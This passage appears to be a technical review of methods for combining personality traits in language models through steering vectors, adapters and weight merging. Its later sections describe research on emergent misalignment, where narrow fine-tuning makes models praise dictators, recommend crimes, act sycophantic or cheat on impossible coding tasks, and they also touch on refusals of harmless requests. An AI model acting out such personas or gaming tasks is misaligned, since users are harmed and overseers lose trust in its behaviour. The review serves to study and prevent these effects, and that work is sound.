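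The scores are also rough. They rise in steps of a tenth, a ninth or an eighth, so each seems to be an average of only 8 to 10 answers. The judge may also give a cheerful answer high marks for several traits at once.

Another of the paper's results looks like a technical error. Subtracting overlaps one vector at a time reversed the conscientiousness and extraversion vectors in Llama, so steering towards the high end lowered the scores by about 3 points. The paper attributes this to the order of the subtractions. But what remains after removing an overlap always points at least partly in the original direction, so subtraction alone can't reverse a vector. A more likely explanation is the software routine for this calculation, which can return a vector with its sign flipped.

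The drawback they stress is lower fluency. For extraversion, fluency fell from 4.9 to 3.8 at the high end and from 4.3 to 3.6 at the low end. But the 4.9 and 4.3 come from their earlier paper, and the fluency scores for openness were about the same under partial and full orthogonalisation, so something other than orthogonalisation may have caused part of the drop. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* also found, however, that full orthogonalisation made steering much weaker, and in the end applied it only to pairs with a similarity above 0.5.

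### Separate layers, averages and unit norms

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, compared four ways of combining vectors in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their traits were writing preferences, such as rhetorical questions, emoji or a formal tone, rather than traits of character. They first found the best layer (16 or 20) and coefficient for each vector, then combined pairs:

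- Orthogonalised: subtract the first vector's direction from the second, multiply each by its own coefficient and add them.
- Different layers: add each vector at its own best layer. If the layers are the same, move one vector down a layer.
- Tuned mean: multiply each vector by its own coefficient and take the average.
- Unit norm: rescale each vector to length 1, average them and multiply by one shared coefficient.

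Steering with one vector gave an average trait score of about 76 out of 100 in Qwen and 72 in Llama. All the methods for combining two vectors scored lower:

| Method | Qwen: trait score | Qwen: coherence | Llama: trait score | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
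| Unit norm, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| Unit norm, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

The first three methods are hard to tell apart because they often amount to the same procedure. When vectors work best at different layers, they can't be averaged or orthogonalised together, so the researchers added each one at its own layer.

The unit norm method produces much more coherent output, probably because it steers less. Subbiah and colleagues set the shared coefficient to twice the average length of the vectors at that layer. Averaging two vectors halves each one's share, so each trait gets a push of about the average length, equivalent to a coefficient of 1. That was the lowest value in their search for the best single-vector coefficients, which went up to 5.

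At layer 20 in Qwen, unit norm also gave the highest trait score, 56.4. Full-strength vectors seem to have pushed the model so far that the traits became weaker, which may also have happened in many of the 171 pairs. In Llama, however, the stronger methods made the traits stronger but reduced coherence. Unit norm also ignores how much steering each trait needs. In Qwen, one trait of each pair averaged 63.0 and the other 49.7.

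With more vectors, the traits became weaker under every method. With four, most methods expressed the preferences barely or not at all, even though the benchmark's designers had chosen compatible sets of preferences. These tests used new tasks, writing summaries and emails, which may also have lowered the scores. Under unit norm, the output became more coherent as vectors were added, as we would expect from averaging, because each trait's share falls from a half to a quarter when two vectors become four. If the vectors are perpendicular, the combined vector also becomes 29% shorter. Subbiah and colleagues suggest raising the shared coefficient as vectors are added, which would mean tuning it again for each number of traits.

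### Fitting each vector to the ones before it

Putting vectors at different layers raises a further problem. A researcher extracts the vector for layer 20 from ordinary activations, but if another vector has already changed layer 15, the activations that reach layer 20 are no longer ordinary. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, try to solve this with a method called Sequential Adaptive Steering. For the Big Five, it works as follows:

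1. For each trait, choose the layer where activations for high and low texts are furthest apart relative to their spread.
2. Train a probe for one trait on ordinary activations, and use its direction as the steering vector.
3. Run the model on texts for another trait while steering with that vector, at strengths chosen at random from a safe range. Record the activations at the other trait's layer.
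4. Train the new trait's probe on these shifted activations together with ordinary ones.
5. Continue until every trait has a vector, each time steering with all the earlier ones.

Random shifts make each new probe rely less on the directions that earlier vectors affect. Suppose texts high and low in agreeableness differ by 2 units on each of two axes, and the variance is 1 on both. The best linear probe weights the axes equally, giving the direction (1, 1). If steering for extraversion adds random shifts along the first axis and raises the variance there to 10, the best direction becomes (0.1, 1). Its cosine similarity to the first axis falls from 0.71 to 0.10, so the new vector overlaps less with extraversion without a separate orthogonalisation step.

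Hoppe and colleagues tested one combination on Llama 3 8B, with high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness. GPT-4 scored the traits from 1 to 5. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is, usually rises as the text deteriorates:

| Method | Extraversion (raise) | Neuroticism (raise) | Agreeableness (lower) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
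| Separately trained probes | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Sequential method | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |
| Sequential method, random layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.79 |

The sequential method moved all three traits much further than separately trained probes did, with a smaller rise in perplexity. But with randomly chosen layers, it barely changed neuroticism and agreeableness and it lowered extraversion, so the results depend on the choice of layers as well as the training method.

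The comparison may be biased toward the new, sequential method. Hoppe and colleagues tuned the coefficients for their combination but don't say whether they tuned them again for the separate probes. A perplexity of 27 suggests that those probes were steering too strongly, and smaller coefficients might have worked better. The sequential method also does better across a range of strengths, but their conference poster describes that comparison as a sweep of a single probe. The main evidence on several traits at once therefore comes from one combination.

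The test also relied on self-description, which is a poor guide to how a model behaves. For each questionnaire item, the steered model wrote a short sentence about itself, such as "I tend to be super critical of others!", and GPT-4 scored the sentences.

Sequential Adaptive Steering needs about 10,000 labelled texts per trait, and activations must be collected again for each vector. It works only within the range of strengths used in training. Hoppe and colleagues expect the safe strength of each vector to fall as more traits are active.

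### Whether a fitted vector is still the same part

Hoppe and colleagues call their vectors "reusable primitives", meaning that users can combine them freely by changing the coefficients. This is true within the set of traits trained together, but it is less clear that a vector keeps its meaning outside that set, because each one depends on the vectors trained before it. Replacing the extraversion vector, for example, may require retraining every vector trained after it. Training the traits in a different order could also produce different vectors for the same trait, and the paper doesn't compare any of the 120 possible orders for five traits.

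On the other hand, a vector trained on both shifted and ordinary activations could be a better general representation of its trait than one trained on ordinary activations alone, because it has had to work in more than one setting.

Orthogonalising a trait vector can also change the character it produces, which the score for that trait alone can hide. One scheme in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* subtracted overlaps only between strongly similar vectors. In Llama, the new extraversion vector raised extraversion by 2.75 points, almost as much as the original's 3.0. But the original also lowered neuroticism by 3.1 points, while the new one changed it by only 0.13. The original made the model more outgoing and calmer, while the new one made it more outgoing with little effect on its calmness. The new vector may be closer to what a developer wants, but it produces a different character under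 the same label, "extraversion".

Extracting a separate vector for each combination, as Zai and colleagues did for pairs of Jungian functions, avoids having to combine single-trait vectors, but each vector then works for only one combination. Covering 19 traits this way would need 171 vectors for the pairs and another 969 for the groups of three.

Solving for the coefficients is the only remedy here that leaves the vectors unchanged, so it makes sense to try it first, with a limit on the total length of the push. If that fails and a researcher changes a vector, the new version should pass the same tests as the old one. The most useful test would combine it with a trait that played no part in its training. For example, a researcher could add a humour vector to the agreeableness vector that Hoppe and colleagues fitted to other Big Five traits, and check whether the agreeableness vector still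 works as well as one trained alone.

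## Combining traits in the model's weights

Developers can add a trait to a model's weights, rather than its activations, by training the model to show the trait and recording how the weights change. They can then scale and add these changes much like steering vectors.

### A trait as a change of weights

*Editing models with task arithmetic* introduced the method for skills rather than traits. To use it for warmth, a researcher fine-tunes a copy of the model on warm dialogues and subtracts the original weights from the new ones:

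φ = θ(warm) − θ(original)

Each θ is the full list of a model's weights, so φ is a list of billions of small changes. Adding a multiple of φ to the original weights gives a new model:

θ′ = θ(original) + αφ

Setting α to 1 gives the fine-tuned model. An α of 0.5 should give a mildly warm model, and an α of −1 a cold one. To make the model rigorous too, the researcher also adds the weight difference for rigour.

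Adapters store the change in less space. Most of a layer's weights are in large tables that turn one list of numbers into another. The full change to a 4,096 by 4,096 table has 16.8 million entries. An adapter stores two thin tables whose product is the change, one 4,096 by r and the other r by 4,096, where r is the adapter's rank. Together they contain about 524,000 numbers at rank 64 and 8,192 at rank 1.

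A rank-1 adapter is close to a steering vector. For an input x, it adds

(a · x) b

where a and b are its two lists of numbers. It always pushes in direction b, but how hard it pushes depends on how far x points along a. A steering vector pushes equally hard on every token, and *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) describes it as a restricted rank-1 adapter. With a suitable a, a warmth adapter could push hard when the user is upset and hardly at all in the middle of a spreadsheet formula.

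Two changes to the same table of weights add exactly, but their effects on the text usually don't, because each layer's output is the next layer's input. Suppose a model has two layers that each multiply their input by 1. Adapter A raises both weights by 0.1, and adapter B raises both by 0.2. For an input of 1, A gives 1.1² = 1.21 and B gives 1.2² = 1.44. Adding their separate effects, 0.21 and 0.44, to the original output of 1 predicts 1.65, but using both adapters gives 1.3² = 1.69. The extra 0.04 comes from one adapter's change in the first layer passing through the other adapter's change in the second. Doubling both adapters quadruples this extra to 0.16, while their separate effects only slightly more than double. Adapters, like steering vectors, should therefore add up best at small scales.

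### Merging five traits

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, applied this to the Big Five in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For each end of each trait, they fine-tuned a model on 10,000 dialogues and subtracted the original weights, which gave ten vectors. They interviewed the models using a Big Five questionnaire, and a GPT model scored the answers from 1 to 5. Interviews are better than multiple-choice answers, but the model is still describing itself. They also analysed the wording of a 300-word self-description.

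Single vectors gave good control in Llama, where the scale correlated with the trait's score at more than 0.9 as it rose from 0.1 to 2.0. Agreeableness scores could range from 1.1 to 4.9, compared with 3.0 to 4.2 for an existing method that steers individual neurons. Scales above 1 made the trait stronger than in the fine-tuned model, and at 2.0 the disagreeable model told its reader "you're just a pawn in my game".

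Next, they merged five vectors at once, one per trait, in all 32 combinations of high and low. The models followed instructions less well when the five scales added up to more than 2, so each vector got a scale between 0.1 and 0.4. These are the average correlations between the intended scale and the measured trait:

| Method | Interview score | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with trait adjectives | 0.83 | 0.29 |
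| Steering individual neurons | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Plain sum of weight changes | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Plain sum with DaRE | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| TIES | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| TIES with DaRE | 0.62 | 0.28 |

The narrower range of scales probably explains much of the drop in correlation from 0.9 to 0.58, which Sun and colleagues attribute to interference between overlapping vectors. If scores rise with scale at the same rate and are equally noisy in both ranges, a correlation of 0.9 over scales from 0.1 to 2.0 shrinks to about 0.7 over scales from −0.4 to 0.4, counting low-trait vectors as negative. The narrower range also favours the prompts, because they could ask for a "very" extraverted character while the merged models got at most 0.4 of each vector.

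DaRE, short for "drop and rescale", sets a random share of each vector's changes to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. With half dropped, as here, (0.2, −0.1, 0.4, 0.3) might become (0.4, 0, 0, 0.6). Two thinned vectors then both change only about a quarter of the weights, so researchers expect them to interfere less. The correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.56 for neuroticism and from 0.53 to 0.64 for agreeableness, but didn't improve for openness.

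The reason DaRE helps is less clear. On average, thinning leaves the dot product of two vectors (u · v) unchanged and doubles their squared lengths. A cosine similarity of 0.3 therefore falls to 0.15, but only because thinning adds random noise to each vector, and whatever the two had in common remains. TIES, which discards small changes and changes whose sign conflicts with the majority, barely helped on its own.

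### What every trait vector has in common

All ten of these vectors had cosine similarities above 0.3 with one another. That is odd for vectors meant to be opposites, such as high and low extraversion. A simple explanation is that each vector is the sum of a common part s and a trait part t:

high = s + t

low = s − t

If s and t are perpendicular, the cosine similarity between high and low is the share of their squared length that comes from s minus the share that comes from t. A similarity of 0.3 means that s accounts for 65% of the squared length and the trait part, t, for 35%.

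The subtraction test supports this. Sun and colleagues subtracted each vector from the original Llama model and scored the result:

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.24 | 3.65 | 2.80 | 4.24 | 2.57 |
| Minus the high vector | 2.28 | 2.76 | 1.35 | 2.60 | 1.30 |
| Minus the low vector | 3.44 | 3.22 | 2.75 | 3.60 | 1.75 |

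They write that subtracting a low vector raised the trait, but in their figures it lowered all five traits. In the two-part model, this happens because subtracting either vector removes s, while the two subtractions change t in opposite directions. The average of the last two rows therefore estimates the effect of removing s, and half their difference estimates the effect of t. Averaged over the five traits, removing s lowers the score by 1.0 point, while t moves it by only 0.45.

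The subtracted models also fell back on disclaimers about being an AI without feelings. The common part is probably something like a habit of talking as a person with a personality, and a judge will give low scores on most traits to a model that has lost that habit.

Subtracting the low model's weights from the high model's would cancel the part they share, since (s + t) − (s − t) = 2t. This is the difference-of-means method applied to weights. In *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues do much the same for writing styles by comparing models trained on contrasting styles. The ten models that Sun and colleagues trained would be enough to try this on the Big Five.

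### Ten adapters and a control

Baines and colleagues tried to remove the common part during training instead. For each of the ten adapters in *Persona Cartography*, they wrote a "constitution", a short first-person description of a model that is high (or low) on one trait and ordinary on the other four. A teacher model, GLM-4.5-Air, wrote answers to questions that matched the description and answers that went against it. They trained the adapter to prefer the answers that matched, then trained it further on text in which the model reflected on its character and talked with itself.

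Having the teacher write both the preferred and the rejected answers was important because its style then appears in both, so training does little to push the adapter toward that style. When Llama wrote the rejected answers instead, the traits were more correlated and the opposite adapters were less clearly opposed. With the teacher's pairs, every high adapter had a negative cosine similarity to its low counterpart.

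Each of the ten adapters shifted its own trait more than any other. Multiplying the high-neuroticism adapter by −1 had much the same effect as using the low-neuroticism adapter. Baines and colleagues tested addition by combining the low-conscientiousness and high-extraversion adapters in Llama 3.1 8B. The judge's scores for those two traits were close to what each adapter gave alone. Scores for the other three traits were harder to predict. In *PERSONA*, by contrast, the side effect of the inventive and nervous vectors also added up.

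They claim that adapters combine "approximately additively" in six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. But they ran the full set of behavioural scores only on Llama 3.1 8B, and relied mostly on a multiple-choice personality questionnaire for the rest. Models describe themselves poorly, so the evidence that the adapters' effects on behaviour add together comes mainly from one small model.

Baines and colleagues trained the adapters at rank 64 and found that the traits stayed strong at ranks as low as 1, so a trait may need only one direction per weight matrix. Even a rank-1 adapter changes matrices throughout the model, though, so a single steering vector at one layer may not have the same effect.

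Merging adapters at larger scales reduces the model's ability. In one experiment, five adapters, one per trait, were merged into Llama at random scales, and the result was tested on MMLU. The model probably lost little ability up to a combined scale of about 2. Beyond that, losses became much more likely, but their size depended on the adapters. Larger models lost much less, so they might be able to hold more than five adapters at useful strengths.

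Combining the agreeableness and conscientiousness adapters, at adjusted scales, made Llama comply less with harmful requests, with little increase in refusals of harmless ones. The agreeableness adapter alone made Llama comply less with jailbreaks but also refuse more harmless requests. The constitution defines agreeableness to include altruism as well as trust and compliance, which may be why a more agreeable model is harder to misuse. The conscientiousness adapter alone had almost no effect on refusals of harmless requests.

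Simple addition doesn't predict this result. If refusals added up, the pair would refuse about as many harmless requests as the agreeableness adapter alone at the same scale. Either the adjusted scale caused the difference or the two adapters interacted. Running the agreeableness adapter alone at the scale it had in the pair would show which.

The most important comparison is with an eleventh adapter, the control, whose constitution told the model not to vary on any of the Big Five. The control changed quite a lot, although it should have changed nothing. In the clearest case, it had almost as large an effect as the high-agreeableness adapter on how often Llama apologises for a mistake it didn't make after a user pushes back. A developer who saw only the high-agreeableness result would conclude that agreeableness causes needless apologies, when most of the effect may come from the training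 procedure.

This matters more for combinations, because if every adapter contains the same unwanted part, a sum of five contains it five times. That repetition could also explain some of the lost ability. A researcher could in principle subtract the control's changes four times to leave one copy, but the common part may be hard to isolate. Baines and colleagues found a direction in weight space that separated all ten adapters from the original model, but when they shifted the adapters along it to try to get purer traits, the traits disappeared.

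A control trained on ordinary instructions and answers would also help, because it would show the effects of fine-tuning in general. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), a reviewer asks for this control in an AI-written study that had compared its trait directions only with random ones.

Weight changes are also hard to treat as coordinates because they depend on the random numbers from which an adapter's training starts. *Weight-space geometry of the 134-adapter zoo*, an unpublished analysis, reports that training the same trait from two different starts gave weight changes with a cosine similarity of only about 0.017, compared with about 0.001 for different traits. Angles between adapters are therefore meaningful only if all of them started from the same numbers. Two perpendicular adapters may still make the model equally warm, just as very different steering vectors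 can produce the same trait score.

### How much of the network a trait uses

Fine-tuning may mostly strengthen traits the model already has. Sun and colleagues found a cosine similarity above 0.9 between a fine-tuned model's activations and those of the original model given a personality prompt. This is weak evidence, because activations for similar inputs tend to be very similar anyway. A more direct approach is to look for the parts of the original model that already carry each trait.

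One way is to count neurons, the intermediate numbers that each layer computes in its feed-forward part, which handles each token separately. *DPN-LE* (2026) measured how far apart each neuron's average values were for high and low levels of a trait, and counted those with a gap of more than 0.8 standard deviations:

| | Llama, layer 12 | Qwen, layer 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 40.5% | 50.1% |
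| Neuroticism | 29.2% | 36.4% |
| Extraversion | 28.8% | 42.1% |
| Conscientiousness | 24.4% | 33.8% |
| Agreeableness | 21.4% | 36.4% |

The traits clearly differ in how many neurons they cover, and openness covers the most in both models. The exact shares depend on the cutoff. In Llama, for example, openness covers 60% of the neurons at a cutoff of 0.5 and 30% at a cutoff of 1. A neuron that responds to a trait does not necessarily cause it.

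The five traits cannot each have separate neurons, because the percentages add up to 144% for Llama and 199% for Qwen. The average neuron in Qwen therefore counts towards about two traits. According to *DPN-LE*, these neurons are also used for general knowledge, so editing them to change the model's character may damage that knowledge too.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, looked for traits in a model's weights. They ran the model on a small set of texts in one character's style and scored each weight by multiplying its size by the average size of the activation it acts on. Then they kept the highest-scoring weights for each output and set the rest to zero. This produces a smaller network and requires no training.

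The characters were the 16 types in Myers–Briggs, a popular scheme that combines four either-or letters, such as E for extraverted or I for introverted. At best, the method switched Llama 2 13B to 12 of the 16 types (75%). On questions about whether the model would act like a power-seeking AI, the best version matched the target 56.5% of the time, compared with 41% for a prompt and 64% for fine-tuning. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would match 50% of the time.

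These subnetworks overlap almost completely. For opposite letters, the sets of weights kept differed by only 0.75 to 1.34%. This isn't surprising, since a weight's size doesn't depend on the character. Ye and colleagues also built a contrastive version that assigns each weight to whichever of two opposite characters scores higher on it. It worked better on most tests, but the rule itself separates the weights, so the separation can't show that the model stores the two characters in different places.

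Removing weights also has a large effect unrelated to the character. At layer 25, the original model and the INFJ subnetwork had a similarity of 0.44, while the INFJ and INFP subnetworks had a similarity of 0.97. A subnetwork computed from neutral text would serve the same purpose as the control adapter, but Ye and colleagues instead compared their subnetworks with prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning.

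Their best causal evidence comes from restoring one part of a layer at a time. Llama 3 8B normally behaves as an ENFJ. After they reduced it to the INFP subnetwork, it gave 15 answers typical of P and 4 typical of J. Restoring one feed-forward table in layer 25 changed these counts to 9 and 10 and left the other letters nearly unchanged, so the missing weights in that table helped produce the P answers. They also cite a table in layer 3, which changed the counts for T and F from 3 and 17 to 9 and 11. But ENFJ and INFP both contain F, so a shift towards T isn't a return to the original character. Restoring that table may simply have disrupted the model's answers.

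Two characters can use nearly the same weights but largely different dictionary features, because the same weights produce different activations for different inputs. In *Persona Subgraphs*, Murugan compared the features active for eight characters in Gemma 2 2B. On average, two characters shared 21% of their combined features, and each character had between 620 and 1,369 features of its own.

### Weights or activations

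Trait changes made in the weights seem to persist through a conversation. Baines and colleagues tried to keep Llama's openness low for 15 turns. A system prompt worked at first, but openness drifted back. An adapter kept it steadily low, and so did activation capping, which stops the activations from moving beyond a set point along one direction. The text was slightly more coherent with the adapter. The study ran only 20 conversations per method and didn't match the methods for strength, so it is better evidence against the prompt than for either of the other methods.

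*Tracing the Persona Circuit* offers a likely reason. Role-playing models often drift when the requested character is still present but too weak to overcome the model's default Assistant behaviour. An adapter or a cap acts on every new token, while a system prompt stays at the start of a growing conversation.

Steering a model's activations takes less preparation than changing its weights. The standard procedure needs a few hundred responses per trait and no training, while Sun and colleagues used 10,000 dialogues for each vector. Ye and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning takes hours to days and that their subnetworks take minutes. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* reports that steering often needs about a tenth as many parameters as adapters. A developer can also change a steering coefficient in the middle of a reply. Merged weights need no extra computation while the model writes,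 but every character needs its own copy of the model, and the five-trait experiment required 128 copies. Keeping the adapters separate avoids the copies but adds some computation.

Traits may be trained into the weights and then steered with activations. *First-Order Steering* (2026) turns trained adapters into steering vectors, and finds that the vectors combine better after a special merging method than after plain addition of the adapters. It uses behaviours chosen to be independent in meaning, so the result may not extend to traits that overlap, such as warmth and patience.

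Neither approach is clearly better at keeping traits independent. Merged weights beat neuron steering in the five-trait experiment, but an ordinary prompt beat both on the interviews. The AI-written study that the reviewer criticised found no advantage for weights once both methods had the same capacity, but it used five hand-picked traits and its results didn't extend to ten.

The training examples probably matter more than whether the change is made to the weights or the activations. Baines and colleagues suspect that some of their adapters' side effects come from the teacher model's own associations. If the teacher's extraverted answers are also friendlier, an adapter trained on them will learn both traits, and a steering vector computed from the same text will include both.

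## Predicting which other traits will move

An adapter trained on extraverted answers that are also friendly will probably make a model friendlier, and better examples would prevent this. But traits can also move together because the model linked them while learning to predict human writing. A forum user who insults one person will probably insult others, and may also be impatient and careless with facts. A model that uses such links predicts the user's next post more accurately. Africa and Irving point out in *Thousand-dimensional structure* that this training doesn't distinguish links a developer would want from links that are merely useful for prediction.

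The simplest way to predict a side effect of steering is to measure the angle between two trait vectors, but this is a poor guide to the effect's size. In *PERSONA*, the "nervous" and "careless" vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.60, yet in one test, steering with the nervous vector raised carelessness only 18% as much as nervousness. If both scores responded equally to steering, we would expect 60%. Carelessness started close to zero, where a judge's scores may be slow to move, which could explain part of the gap.

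### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can have much larger side effects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it malicious on unrelated topics. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code (summarised in Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). Afterwards, it praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code.

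A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions that the researchers had selected and 6% on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing which questions were asked.

As a control, Betley and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same vulnerable code but presented the code as material for a security course. This copy showed little of the broad misalignment, so the code alone can't have caused it. The misalignment seems to depend on what the code implies about whoever writes it.

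*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect in four open models by training them on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of answers to the eight questions were misaligned. After training on good advice in the same fields, the highest rate was 0.4%.

### The features behind it

At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million dictionary features:

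1. They ran GPT-4o on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning it on harmful data, and picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose the most.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.
3. They read the texts that activated the ten features most strongly.

Wang and colleagues called the feature with the strongest effect the "toxic persona" feature because it was active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. Several of the other features were about sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice and sarcastic dialogue in fiction. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for bad answers, the model sometimes mentioned a "bad boy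 persona" in its written reasoning.

The features also help predict what kind of misbehaviour will follow. GPT-4o gave more satirical and absurd answers after training on obviously wrong advice than after training on subtly wrong advice, and its "sarcasm in fiction" feature was more active. The copies trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control. But steering with a single feature never produced the same mixture of misbehaviour seen in any fine-tuned copy, so several features probably act together.

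A feature that rises after fine-tuning doesn't necessarily cause misalignment. Vetter and colleagues steered their models with 25 to 39 hand-picked features each, and only 20% of these features caused misalignment. The size of a feature's rise didn't predict how much misalignment it caused, but reading what the features were about did help find the ones that caused it. In three of the models, features picked at random from the same group caused misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2 to 5% for the hand-picked ones. The strongest feature, in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, a higher rate than in any of the fine-tuned models.

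Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web pages for the text that activated these features most. They found fan pages about villains, stories of domination, and a lot of sarcastic opinion writing. If the model learned its villain characters from such pages, training on them again might bring those characters back. They turned the pages into questions and answers, lightly cleaned them up, and trained three of the models on them. In the most affected model, 4.6% of answers were misaligned and a third were incoherent.

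Training on new question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same pages made up to 10.8% of answers misaligned, with only 5% incoherent. In Gemma 3, pairs based on random pages made 4.0% of answers misaligned, compared with 10.4% for the selected pages under the same settings. The subject matter therefore contributes, but so does either the format or the style of model-written text. The format may matter because a page describing a villain isn't an example of an assistant behaving like one, so searching the training data for worrying topics to predict side effects could flag the wrong documents.

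### Predicting the change before training

Features and trait vectors can give early warning of changes in a model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples in different proportions. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice, or 75% of the code, was incorrect. But the toxic persona feature became substantially more active at only 5% incorrect data, when the model still scored zero for misalignment.

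Anthropic tested whether trait vectors can predict from the training data alone how a model's traits will change. It built datasets that made models more evil, sycophantic or prone to inventing facts. Some were not obviously about character. Training on wrong answers to maths problems, for example, increased all three traits. How strongly a dataset activated each trait vector was a good predictor of which traits it would produce.

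The researchers also tested this on a million real conversations between people and chatbots. For each trait, they selected the conversations with the highest and lowest predicted effect and trained a model on each group. Training on the high group increased the trait more than training on a random sample did, and the low group usually did the reverse. This held even after an LLM judge had removed the conversations that openly showed the trait. For instance, requests for romantic role-play activated the sycophancy vector, and answers to vague questions encouraged the model to make things up, both of which a human reviewer could easily miss.

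The vector used to predict a change in a trait can also help prevent it. Anthropic's researchers steered the model towards the unwanted trait during training and stopped steering afterwards. Because the vector already supplied the trait, the weights did not have to change as much to produce it. This kept the model's behaviour good with little or no loss on MMLU, whereas subtracting the vector after training lowered MMLU scores.

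These tests cover three traits that the researchers chose beforehand. A trait without a vector would get no warning.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, asked a narrower question, which is how far a bad habit learned on one topic spreads to others. They trained five models on unsafe medical or sports advice, or on sycophantic answers about law or medicine, while varying settings such as the learning rate and the amount of data. Then they compared how often each model showed the habit on the training topic and on other topics. The relationship is close to a straight line after a transformation:

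z(other topic) ≈ α + β z(training topic)

Here z is the point on a standard normal distribution below which the observed fraction lies, so a rate of 50% has a z of 0 and a rate of 84% has a z of 1. Suppose α is −1 and β is 0.6. If a model gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time, its predicted rate of unsafe advice on home repairs is 16%. If it gives unsafe medical advice 84% of the time, the predicted rate for home repairs is 34%.

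For each of the 14 pairs of topics in the main analysis, a single line explained at least 90% of the variation across the models. Predicting models left out of the fit was harder, with a median of 94% of the variation explained for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe advice. Common ways of limiting what a model learns, such as small adapters, barely changed the slope. Training only the last three layers reduced the slope for unsafe advice, so the model could learn the habit on one topic and show less of it on others. Sycophancy spread almost completely whichever layers were trained.

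The line predicts where one trait will appear, but not which other traits will change with it. To predict those changes, a researcher would need a line for each pair of traits, and those lines might not be as straight.

### Training good traits

If traits are linked, training a few good ones should improve others. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They chose 15 traits, including honesty, fairness, caution about irreversible harm and openness to correction. A language model wrote realistic conversations in 12 fields that tested each trait, with criteria for a good response. These conversations made up 5% of the training data for one model, while a baseline model got the same amount of ordinary training instead.

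The first model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, by an average of 9.1 points across all 53. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. Many of these evaluations measure honesty or deception, which the training targeted directly, so the 44 improvements don't represent 44 separate traits that improved without direct training.

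A second experiment is stronger evidence of linked traits. Jagadeesh and colleagues limited the special data to conversations about health and tested the model on other subjects. It improved on 17 of 19 evaluations, 14 of them significantly. On impossible coding tasks, its score for not cheating rose from 14% to 40%. On a test of general misalignment, it gained 3.7 points, which could be due to chance.

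The researchers trained all the traits together, so the study can't show which trait improved which evaluation. Training 15 models, each with one trait left out, would help, as would checking whether the evaluations that improved most were the ones most closely correlated with the trained traits beforehand.

The correlations between evaluations were weak, so good traits should not all be expected to move together. Across a range of OpenAI models, pairs of alignment evaluations had an average rank correlation of 0.11. The first principal component explained 28% of the variation, compared with 15 to 21% for shuffled scores. There is a common factor, but a developer who measured only that would miss most of the differences between models.

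### Reweighting whole characters

The persona selection model, set out by Marks and colleagues, offers an explanation for these links. On this view, each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. Training on an answer makes characters who would give it more likely, and so makes their other traits more likely too.

Bayes' rule describes how this would work:

P(character | reply) = P(reply | character) × P(character) / P(reply)

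Suppose, for simplicity, that the Assistant could be one of three characters. The numbers are invented:

| | Careful helper | Careless coder | Malicious coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Chance of writing insecure code unasked | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Probability after one insecure reply | 33% | 30% | 37% |
| Probability after two insecure replies | 2% | 14% | 85% |
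| Chance of giving harmful advice | 0% | 5% | 60% |

At the start, the overall chance of harmful advice is 0.08 × 5% + 0.02 × 60% = 1.6%. It rises to 24% after one insecure reply and 52% after two, although neither reply contained advice. If the user had asked for insecure code for a security class, all three characters might have written it with the same probability. The reply would then be no evidence about the character, and the chance of harmful advice would stay at 1.6%.

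Developers can use this on purpose through "inoculation prompting", in which they add a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts so that a model learns from the examples without becoming malicious. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

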